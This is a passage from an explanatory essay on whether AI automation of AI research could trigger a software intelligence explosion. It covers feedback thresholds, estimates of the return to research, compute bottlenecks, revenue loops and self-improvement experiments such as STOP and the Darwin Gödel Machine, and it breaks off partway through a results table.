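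None of these dates is a forecast. Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts. He has no direct estimates of the gain, how steeply closure rises or how quickly research gets harder, and he chose values that would produce different kinds of trajectory. The 0.45 years in the last row is particularly hard to take literally. It is shorter than the half-year delay, so superintelligence arrives before the first AGI-level systems have contributed anything to research.

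### Three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related threshold from quantities that AI companies could measure. Their loop has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is above 1:

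return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the least obvious of the three. Call algorithmic efficiency A. Its level affects the rate of new improvements in two ways. There is a direct effect, with an elasticity of s, which is below 1 if improvements get harder to find quickly enough. There is also the effect through capability and research effort, with an elasticity of e × p × q, where e links effort to new improvements, p links capability to effort and q links efficiency to capability. The feedback exponent is the sum of the two, so acceleration requires

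s + epq > 1

Moving s to the other side and dividing by 1 − s (assuming that s is below 1) gives

[e/(1 − s)] × p × q > 1

The bracket is the return to research. It compares how much extra effort helps with how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Suppose there is one researcher at first, and the first doubling takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18. The workforce doubles each time, but the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The return to research is about 0.6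 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

The threshold in that example is a return of exactly 1, because AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, so the other two elasticities multiply to 1. In a laboratory where AI does only part of the work, they could multiply to much less, so a return above 1 isn't enough to start an acceleration today.

Software can still improve quickly when the return is too low for progress to accelerate. If the return were 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold within a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the return separately from the initial speed-up, which sets the pace when full automation begins. The return determines whether that pace then rises or falls.

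### The 15% threshold

To estimate the loop's current strength, Cunningham and colleagues first estimate the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling every year, and research effort has been growing about as fast, so they set the return to 1. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use the finding that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

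That leaves the response of research effort to capability, for which there is hardly any direct evidence. They therefore work out how large it would have to be:

1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

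The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

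At 9%, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to roughly another 0.56% gain. This feedback is enough to make progress noticeably faster, but not to keep it accelerating if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It comes from staff's reports of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, and the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research also needs experiments as well as labour, so making engineers more productive raises research effort by a smaller percentage. If labour makes up a third of the total input, roughly its share of training costs in one estimate they cite, the 9% falls to about 3%.

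However, the condition depends on how much the next ECI point raises productivity, and an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If each of the first eleven points had raised productivity by 6% and each of the last five by 17%, the total would still be about fourfold, but the loop would already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

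Starting capability could matter if the loop gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable system would then be closer to the threshold. But a laboratory that starts with a less capable system can still reach the threshold later, as long as its staff and chip supply keep raising capability.

### Estimates of the return to research

The 15% threshold assumes a return to research of 1, and it depends heavily on that value. If the return is 0.6, each ECI point has to raise research productivity by 26%. The requirement falls to 13% at a return of 1.2 and to 9% at about 1.8. The current estimate would already meet the 9% requirement.

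The most thorough published estimates come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. They use a standard equation from growth economics:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

I is research input, λ measures how much extra input speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. The return to research is λ/β. The last column below shows where each estimate would put the threshold if it also held for today's language models.

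| Field | Return to research | Uncertainty | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 19% |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 14% |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 10% |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4% |

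The ranges are 90% intervals, and in every field except SAT solvers they include values above and below 1. Outside chess, each estimate compares a single figure for how fast efficiency improved with the number of people publishing in the field. With so little data, the results depend a good deal on prior assumptions.

Chess has far better data, with 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Even there, the estimate isn't significantly below 1. The tests also may not have caused the progress, since developers may test more when a promising idea comes along.

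The chess data also show a weakness in the simplest method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which suggests a return of 2.4. The more careful method gives 0.83. In the calibration above, a return of 2.4 would put the threshold at 6%, below the 9% estimate, while 0.83 would put it at 19%, well above. Cunningham and colleagues use the simple ratio, which they note is exact only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. They consider steady growth a reasonable approximation for the past but don't expect it to hold once AI starts to speed up research. The two methods agreed much more closely in the other four fields.

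Later work hasn't settled whether the return is above 1. Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, as the closest of these fields to frontier AI, and concludes that the return is probably above 1. It adds that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI points to a value at least as high for language models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as its default. Forethought and *GATE* both rely on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Ho and Whitfill find in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that allowing for scarce computing power cuts the effective return by about a factor of three, to below 1.

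The speed of algorithmic progress is also in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. If research effort still tripled each year, tenfold growth would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%. The GPT-2 measure, which puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year, would raise the threshold to 18%. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold a year. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing that quickly and efficiency is not, the return is below 1.

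The loop probably wasn't self-sustaining on average over the period Cunningham and colleagues studied. Even under the tenfold estimate, which puts the threshold at 7%, the loop would fall short if the true gain in research effort is nearer 3% than 9%. The case for crossing the threshold soon depends on the gain per point having risen sharply with the latest models, which these figures can't rule out. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish data that would show whether it has, including how much they spend on running AI for research and how much of their technical progress comes from AI.

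### Why a crossing may not last

A system that crosses the threshold can fall back below it. This always happens in Burtsev's scenarios, because he fixes the limit of current methods at x = 1 and research gets harder without bound as capability approaches that limit. Even with a gain of 15, the reproduction number drops below 1 at about x = 0.87. A new type of architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another burst, so his model allows several bursts with slower periods in between.

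Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for a different reason. They think AI will probably be better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement raises this to 1.98 times, and no improvement can raise it to 2. The loop may be strong at first, but it weakens as the other process comes to account for nearly all of the compute.

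Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help least where checking takes many resources, as with new architectures whose value only becomes clear in large training runs.

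Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots in an orchard. The robots pick faster and more cheaply than people, but can't reach the top of the tree. If ρ is the share of apples within their reach, and effort is in suitable units, then

apples left = ρe^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − ρ)e^(−human effort)

The second term doesn't shrink, however much a company spends on agents. If ρ is 0.6, agents working alone leave at least 40% of the apples on the tree. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, the agents find only half as many, but the minimum left on the tree falls to 20%. How useful agents appear therefore depends on where they start. On a program that nobody has optimised, they make rapid progress and then get stuck far from the best human result. On a highly optimised program, they contribute less but can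 improve on the record.

In this model, each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress, whereas in most other models of automated research, better AI makes progress permanently faster. Once the agents have made the discoveries they are capable of, their returns collapse, and progress goes back to the human rate until stronger agents arrive. Actual progress could still look smooth, because companies release models often and each human discovery can open up new work for agents.

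The evidence from early 2026 fits this picture fairly well. In March Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, a new optimisation method devised by people cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. METR later measured agents' progress in the same contest against their budget, and found that it levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but its returns diminished much more slowly.

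Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's contribution to such a problem was worth between a week and a month of a professional's time. Running the agent twice doesn't double that, because the first run has already made the easy improvements. All of this evidence comes from small, well-defined problems and from AI models that companies have since replaced. The orchard model predicts another jump whenever agents become more capable, so an old plateau isn't a reason to expect that newer agents will stop at the same level.

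Agents that work on AI research also affect their successors' reach. In the second version of the model, each generation of robots picks every apple it can reach, and the total harvest determines how tall the next generation is. Below a minimum harvest, nobody can build a useful robot. Above it, small gains grow if the density of apples at the robots' current height, multiplied by the height gained per apple, is above 1.

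This version does have a threshold in starting capability. If a tree has apples spread evenly from 0 to 1 and no human pickers, and each generation's reach is twice the amount by which the harvest exceeds 0.2, then the product is 2 at every height, so the condition for self-sustaining progress is met everywhere. Robots that start with a reach of 0.41 have successors that reach 0.42, 0.44, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.72, and the generation after that can pick the whole tree. Robots that start at 0.39 have successors that reach only 0.38, where every apple has already been picked, so progress stops. If people then picked another 2% of the apples from higher up, the next generation would reach 0.42, and progress would start again.

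## Starting stocks of compute and research labour

More chips and researchers immediately speed up a laboratory's progress. In the simplest growth equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is capability, these inputs are part of k, and the time needed to reach any level of capability is inversely proportional to k. If a larger starting stock doubles k, a system with r = 2 reaches infinite capability in the equation after six months instead of a year. A system with r = 0.5 reaches in five years the capability it would otherwise have reached in ten, but its growth still slows in the same way.

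A lead in k also grows over time, unlike a head start in capability. A system that starts 1% more capable than its rival stays 3.6 days ahead. If its k is 1% higher instead, it reaches every level 1% sooner, so it is 36 days ahead at a level that takes its rival ten years. The lead stops growing if the rival then buys enough chips to match the leader's k.

In Burtsev's model, a bigger budget can't make progress arbitrarily fast, because the development cycle limits how quickly small gains compound. With a reproduction number of 2 and a half-year cycle, a small gain can at most quadruple in a year.

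In the basic version of Burtsev's model, more chips or staff don't change the reproduction number, but he allows for exceptions. Extra compute could let more of the AI's ideas survive the development pipeline. In the earlier example, half of the gain from better AI survived, and the reproduction number was 0.75. If extra chips raised that share to 90%, the number would be 1.35, above the threshold. The starting stock can therefore affect the shape of takeoff as well as its speed, if a shortage of compute is limiting the feedback.

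### What the compute is for

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute. Training compute produces the finished model, experimental compute tests new ideas, and inference compute runs trained models, including those that work as AI researchers. A laboratory can move many of its chips from one use to another, but chips running experiments are unavailable for running AI researchers.

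Inference compute and model efficiency together determine how many AI systems a laboratory can run as researchers. There is no public data on how much of their research budgets companies spend on inference compute. Experiments also use a large share of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't end up in a product.

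Training compute may limit what better algorithms can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising it further does nothing. Doubling T would raise the ceiling to 40,000. If AI development worked like this, a laboratory's starting stock of training compute would determine how far better software alone could take it.

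Some evidence supports a weaker version. One cited estimate puts algorithmic progress at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers kept building larger models. If training compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that don't need more compute.

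### How far labour can replace experiments

The main dispute is about experiments. AI could multiply the research labour in a laboratory without adding a single chip for testing ideas, and whether that would speed up progress much depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) is

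F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise.

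In the table below, compute and labour both start at 1 with equal weights. Labour then increases while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

A hundredfold increase in labour raises output tenfold if σ is 1, but doesn't quite double it if σ is 0.5.

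When σ is low, two laboratories with the same research output today can gain very different amounts from extra labour, depending on their starting mix of compute and labour. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that two laboratories have equal output, one with 10 units of compute and 1 of labour, and the other with 1 unit of compute and 10 of labour. If AI then multiplies the labour in both by 100, output rises tenfold at the laboratory with more compute and by only 10% at the one with more staff.

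Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES formula into a model of AI research in which AI can do everything a human researcher does:

dA/dt = θA^s F^λ

As before, s is the direct effect of past progress on new improvements and λ is the effect of extra research. θ is a constant. With all compute fixed, progress accelerates without limit if

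- s + λ > 1, when σ is above 1
- s + (1 − γ)λ > 1, when σ is exactly 1
- s > 1, when σ is below 1.

The size of the starting stocks doesn't appear in any of these conditions. If s were above 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff and no help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 practically rules out an explosion from software alone. A large temporary speed-up is still possible. With σ at 0.83, research output could rise almost 32-fold before the shortage of experiments stopped the rise.

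### What the laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, a company that keeps its costs down should respond by using much more compute per employee.

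The companies increased their compute per employee by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. That gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could replace compute quite easily.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and those runs kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, although each unit of compute got cheaper. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

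Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely, which counts against the estimate of 2.58. The other estimate rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and it means that once the regression controls for training compute, the ratio it is supposed to explain varies only with headcount.

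The assumed third is also very different from the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, though the two figures may define training differently. The ratio would bias the estimates if it changed over the decade, but not if it was wrong but constant. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it changed.

Even the favourable result depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and research labour complements rather than substitutes. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but that is hard to accept for this one. The difference may not matter much at first, because a σ of 0.89 with equal weights caps research output at about 300 times today's level.

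In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill calculated the threefold cut in the return to research for the middle case, where σ is 1. They estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes to compute. If spending shares reflect how much each input contributes, γ is about two-thirds, and labour accounts for only a third of the effect of research effort on progress. Their figures for the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022 imply a return to research of about 0.96, which falls to 0.32 when AI can increase only the labour.

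### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) predates Whitfill and Wu's estimates by a few months. It responds to an argument from Epoch AI that used a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this value would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. Estimates of σ for other parts of the economy would put the limit anywhere from about twofold to a hundredfold.

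Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas takeoff could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers' median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best employee instead of its median one.

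His most important reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, as Forethought had also argued in its earlier report on automating AI research. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to the CES formula then double, and so does output, whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is then s + λ > 1 again, the same as with no bottleneck.

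This doesn't work if the experiments have to be near the frontier. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute a small experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training run more powerful by the same proportion, so the number of experiments at that scale stays the same. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against one around 0.7, because the number of researchers rose enormously over the same period and could have partly made up for the fall in experiments.

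Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. He bases this mainly on how much faster he thinks progress would be with unlimited superintelligent researchers and today's chips. He finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. He reached that judgement by thinking through what such researchers could do and talking to people in the field. A sceptic who expected a lower maximum would arrive at a lower σ.

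Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early part of a software explosion, because the values in his range for σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, give similar results until labour has risen about 100,000-fold. But the results already differ about threefold when labour has risen a thousandfold. With equal weights on labour and compute, research output rises 32-fold if σ is 1 and about tenfold if it is 0.83. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

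Experiments could narrow this range. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring what they discover. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, but very few organisations have enough compute for the frontier training run this would require. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options, such as using AI agents in place of human researchers, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. In September 2026 they still considered Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

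### When AI can do only some of the work

While some research tasks still need people, the starting number of human researchers matters too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in his baseline. Even if AI labour were unlimited, research output couldn't exceed

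L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. With half of the tasks automated, the limit is about six times what the human staff could do alone. With 90% automated, it is about 370 times. Doubling the staff doubles the limit in both cases.

Research output is also limited by the total supply of labour, human and AI combined. If a laboratory has enough inference compute for AI to do as much research work as its human staff, automating more tasks can at most double its output. To exceed that limit, it needs more chips or more efficient AI.

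Tadepalli finds that progress can keep accelerating with fixed staff and chips only if both the share of tasks AI can do and its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute, improve quickly enough. Neither can make up for the other. This condition also doesn't depend on the stocks of researchers and chips. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to be above 1. When he varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, both were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by up to a factor of ten.

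Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experimental and training compute, so his 49% doesn't bear on the dispute between Davidson and the sceptics. The share would presumably be lower if experiments turned out to be scarce.

### When the chips aren't there to run it

A laboratory could also discover how to build a very capable system before it has the chips and power to run one. Burtsev measures this with "physical headroom", the compute available on the date when software would reach AGI, divided by the compute AGI needs. He applies it to the earlier scenario with a gain of 3, in which AGI and superintelligence are about 12 years apart. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows by about 28% a year.

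With a headroom of 8, infrastructure stays ahead of software, and neither AGI nor superintelligence is delayed. With a headroom of 2, AGI arrives on time, but capacity runs short before superintelligence. Burtsev's assumptions imply that superintelligence is then delayed by about four years. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough compute for AGI when the software is ready, so AGI is delayed by a little over a year and superintelligence by nearly eight.

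All of these delays depend on compute growing slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a headroom of 0.75 would delay AGI by about three months and would not delay superintelligence. Growth that fast may not last the decade or more that the scenario covers. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

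The chip shortage in these scenarios affects only which systems a laboratory can deploy. Its research continues as before, and the reproduction number at each level of capability stays the same. If the laboratory also needed those chips to run its AI researchers, the shortage would probably slow software progress.

### Capability that pays for its own compute

The discussion so far has assumed that the stock of chips is fixed or grows independently of AI progress. But more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model, using a condition that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek derived in 2026.

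When several stocks grow at once, their combined feedback can accelerate progress even if each stock's effect on its own growth is weak. Suppose that a 1% increase in either algorithmic efficiency or compute makes that stock grow 0.6% faster and the other grow 0.5% faster. Neither stock could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both rise by 1%, both grow 1.1% faster, and progress accelerates.

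The 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, or matrix, formed by these four numbers. For any number of stocks, the dominant eigenvalue measures the strength of the feedback when the stocks grow in the proportions that sustain one another, and the condition for acceleration is that it exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, and the three kinds of compute. If revenue turns into chips and data one for one, the condition is that three terms add up to more than 1:

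- the core loop from better algorithms to more capable AI researchers
- the response of revenue to capability, multiplied by the response of capability to training compute and data
- the response of revenue to capability, multiplied by the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency and by the response of new improvements to experimental and inference compute, and divided by 1 − s.

The core loop therefore doesn't have to reach 1 by itself. On the earlier rough figures, it is about 0.56, or about 0.2 if AI speeds up only research labour and not experiments. If compute makes up two-thirds of research input and data plays no part, the other two terms would bring the total to 1 once each extra ECI point raised revenue by about 4%, or about 7% if the core loop is only 0.2.

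That figure isn't high for a single company, since AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But much of that growth may have come from people discovering what existing models could do, and nobody has measured how much came from better models. Extra revenue also buys fewer chips if every company is bidding for them. For the whole economy, 4% more output from a step as small as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would be extraordinary. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

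Meeting the condition would not guarantee a fast takeoff. Companies can copy software in minutes but need years to build data centres and chip factories, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

### When a poor start catches up

The strength of the economic loop also affects whether a company that starts with little compute can catch up. Chips fail and become obsolete, so the loss term that was doubtful for algorithms makes sense for compute. Suppose two companies each lose 20% of their compute every year and replace it out of revenue. One starts with 4 units of compute, K, and the other with 1.

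If revenue has diminishing returns to compute, the poorer company catches up. For example, purchases might rise with the square root of compute:

dK/dt = √K − 0.2K

Both companies approach 25 units. After ten years they have 15.2 and 12.4, so the richer one has about 1.2 times as much as the other, down from four times at the start.

If revenue rises more than in proportion to compute, the loop entrenches the richer company. With

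dK/dt = 0.1K² − 0.2K

a company needs more than 2 units for its purchases to exceed its losses. The one with 4 units reaches infinite compute in the model after about three and a half years. By then the other has lost a third of the little it had.

Money from investors can remove this threshold. If investors paid for another 0.2 units a year at each company, the poorer company would also grow without limit, but it would blow up more than 12 years after the richer one.

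Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. A company with few chips can therefore still catch up if investors believe in it. Its starting stock of chips would matter much more if outside investment ended and each company could spend only its own revenue.

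## Starting model and training data: what self-training experiments show

Two laboratories with the same chips, staff and training method can get very different results if they start with different models. In experiments on real language models, two models with the same starting test score can end up with different scores, and a model that starts with a lower score can overtake one that starts higher, though neither can happen in the simplest growth equations.

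### Equal scores, unequal gains

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, are about the same size and began with similarly low scores. Both were trained with the same reinforcement learning method, in which the model attempts each puzzle four times and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

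The difference seems to come from habits that the starting score doesn't measure. Before training, Qwen already checked some of its intermediate results and sometimes abandoned an approach that wasn't working. It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Size alone doesn't produce these habits, since a Llama model more than 20 times as large still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

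To test whether the habits caused the gains, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on worked solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only filler text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so longer answers weren't enough. Examples that showed the habits but had wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones.

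That last result makes sense because the rules of Countdown determine which answers are correct, so reinforcement learning can teach correctness later. But it can't reward a habit that never appears. If a model backtracks in one attempt out of ten, at least one of its four attempts will include backtracking on about 34% of puzzles. If it backtracks once in a thousand attempts, the share falls to 0.4%, and training has almost nothing to reinforce.

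Training that ranks a model's attempts against one another can stall if all the attempts are about equally bad, because the ranking is then mostly noise. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was trained this way to produce formal descriptions of business processes. Without preparatory training on the format, its score for correct syntax stalled at 0.664, below the worst of the versions that had such training. The same unprepared model reached 0.885 on a measure that rewards simplicity, so its starting point was adequate for that skill but not for correct syntax.

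Gandhi and colleagues also changed the starting data directly. They sorted mathematical web pages by how often the reasoning habits appeared, had a model rewrite them in a common format, and made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens (word fragments) each. The two resulting versions of Llama performed equally well before reinforcement learning. During it, the version trained on the set rich in these habits improved as much as Qwen, while the other improved little. Modern language models learn from trillions of tokens, so a tiny amount of well-chosen data made a large difference to how fast the model improved.

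These results come from two small models and one puzzle. Gandhi and colleagues expect other habits to matter in coding or creative writing. They describe the habits they studied as necessary for improvement, but their experiments mainly show that adding them is enough in this case. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also wrote the example solutions, so Llama had help overcoming its poor start. It may not have needed that help, since the method in *SkillFactory* prepares a model for reinforcement learning by rearranging its own outputs into examples of such habits, with no stronger teacher.

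### A better improver that starts behind

In an older experiment, the system that started with the lower score overtook the one that started higher. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code. They don't regard this as full recursive self-improvement because the language model stayed the same.

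On a problem of finding a hidden rule in noisy data, the original improver scored 61% with GPT-4 and 65% with the weaker GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. It fell with GPT-3.5 and with a third model, Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%.

The starting scores alone would have led an evaluator to choose the wrong model. GPT-4 scored lower at the start partly because it more often wrote complex solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network for a thousand passes through the data. GPT-3.5's ideas were reasonable, but it often implemented them badly, and a mistake in the improver harms every later round.

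The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the 2026 results are also uneven. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), several recent models went through the same cycle of playing a game, reflecting on feedback and building materials for later play. On a small Go board, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 20% to 80% on new test games of the kind it had practised, and from 0% to 50% on games outside that range. Claude Opus 4.8 got worse at Go but much better at Hex, another board game. GPT-5.6 Sol improved most on the board games combined, but its score in NetHack, a long adventure game, fell from about 570 to 420. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 started with similar NetHack scores, about 680 and 700, and finished at 800 and 730.

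These experiments therefore haven't found a single number that measures a model's ability to improve itself. Models may also differ in how long they keep modifying themselves. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 self-modification experiments on six models, in which when a model stopped changing itself depended more on the model than on its objective. Hidden settings chosen by the companies could explain some of the difference between models.

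### Keeping the ancestors

Coding agents, which combine a language model with software that gives it tools and instructions, can rewrite that software. In theory, a "Gödel machine" would change itself only in ways it had proved beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced them with tests. The system began with one agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and a file editor. At each step, the system picked an agent from an archive, had it change its own code, tested the new agent, and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

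After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, up from 20% at the start. Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions from the same starting agent and tested all of them on a second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
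| Builds only on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
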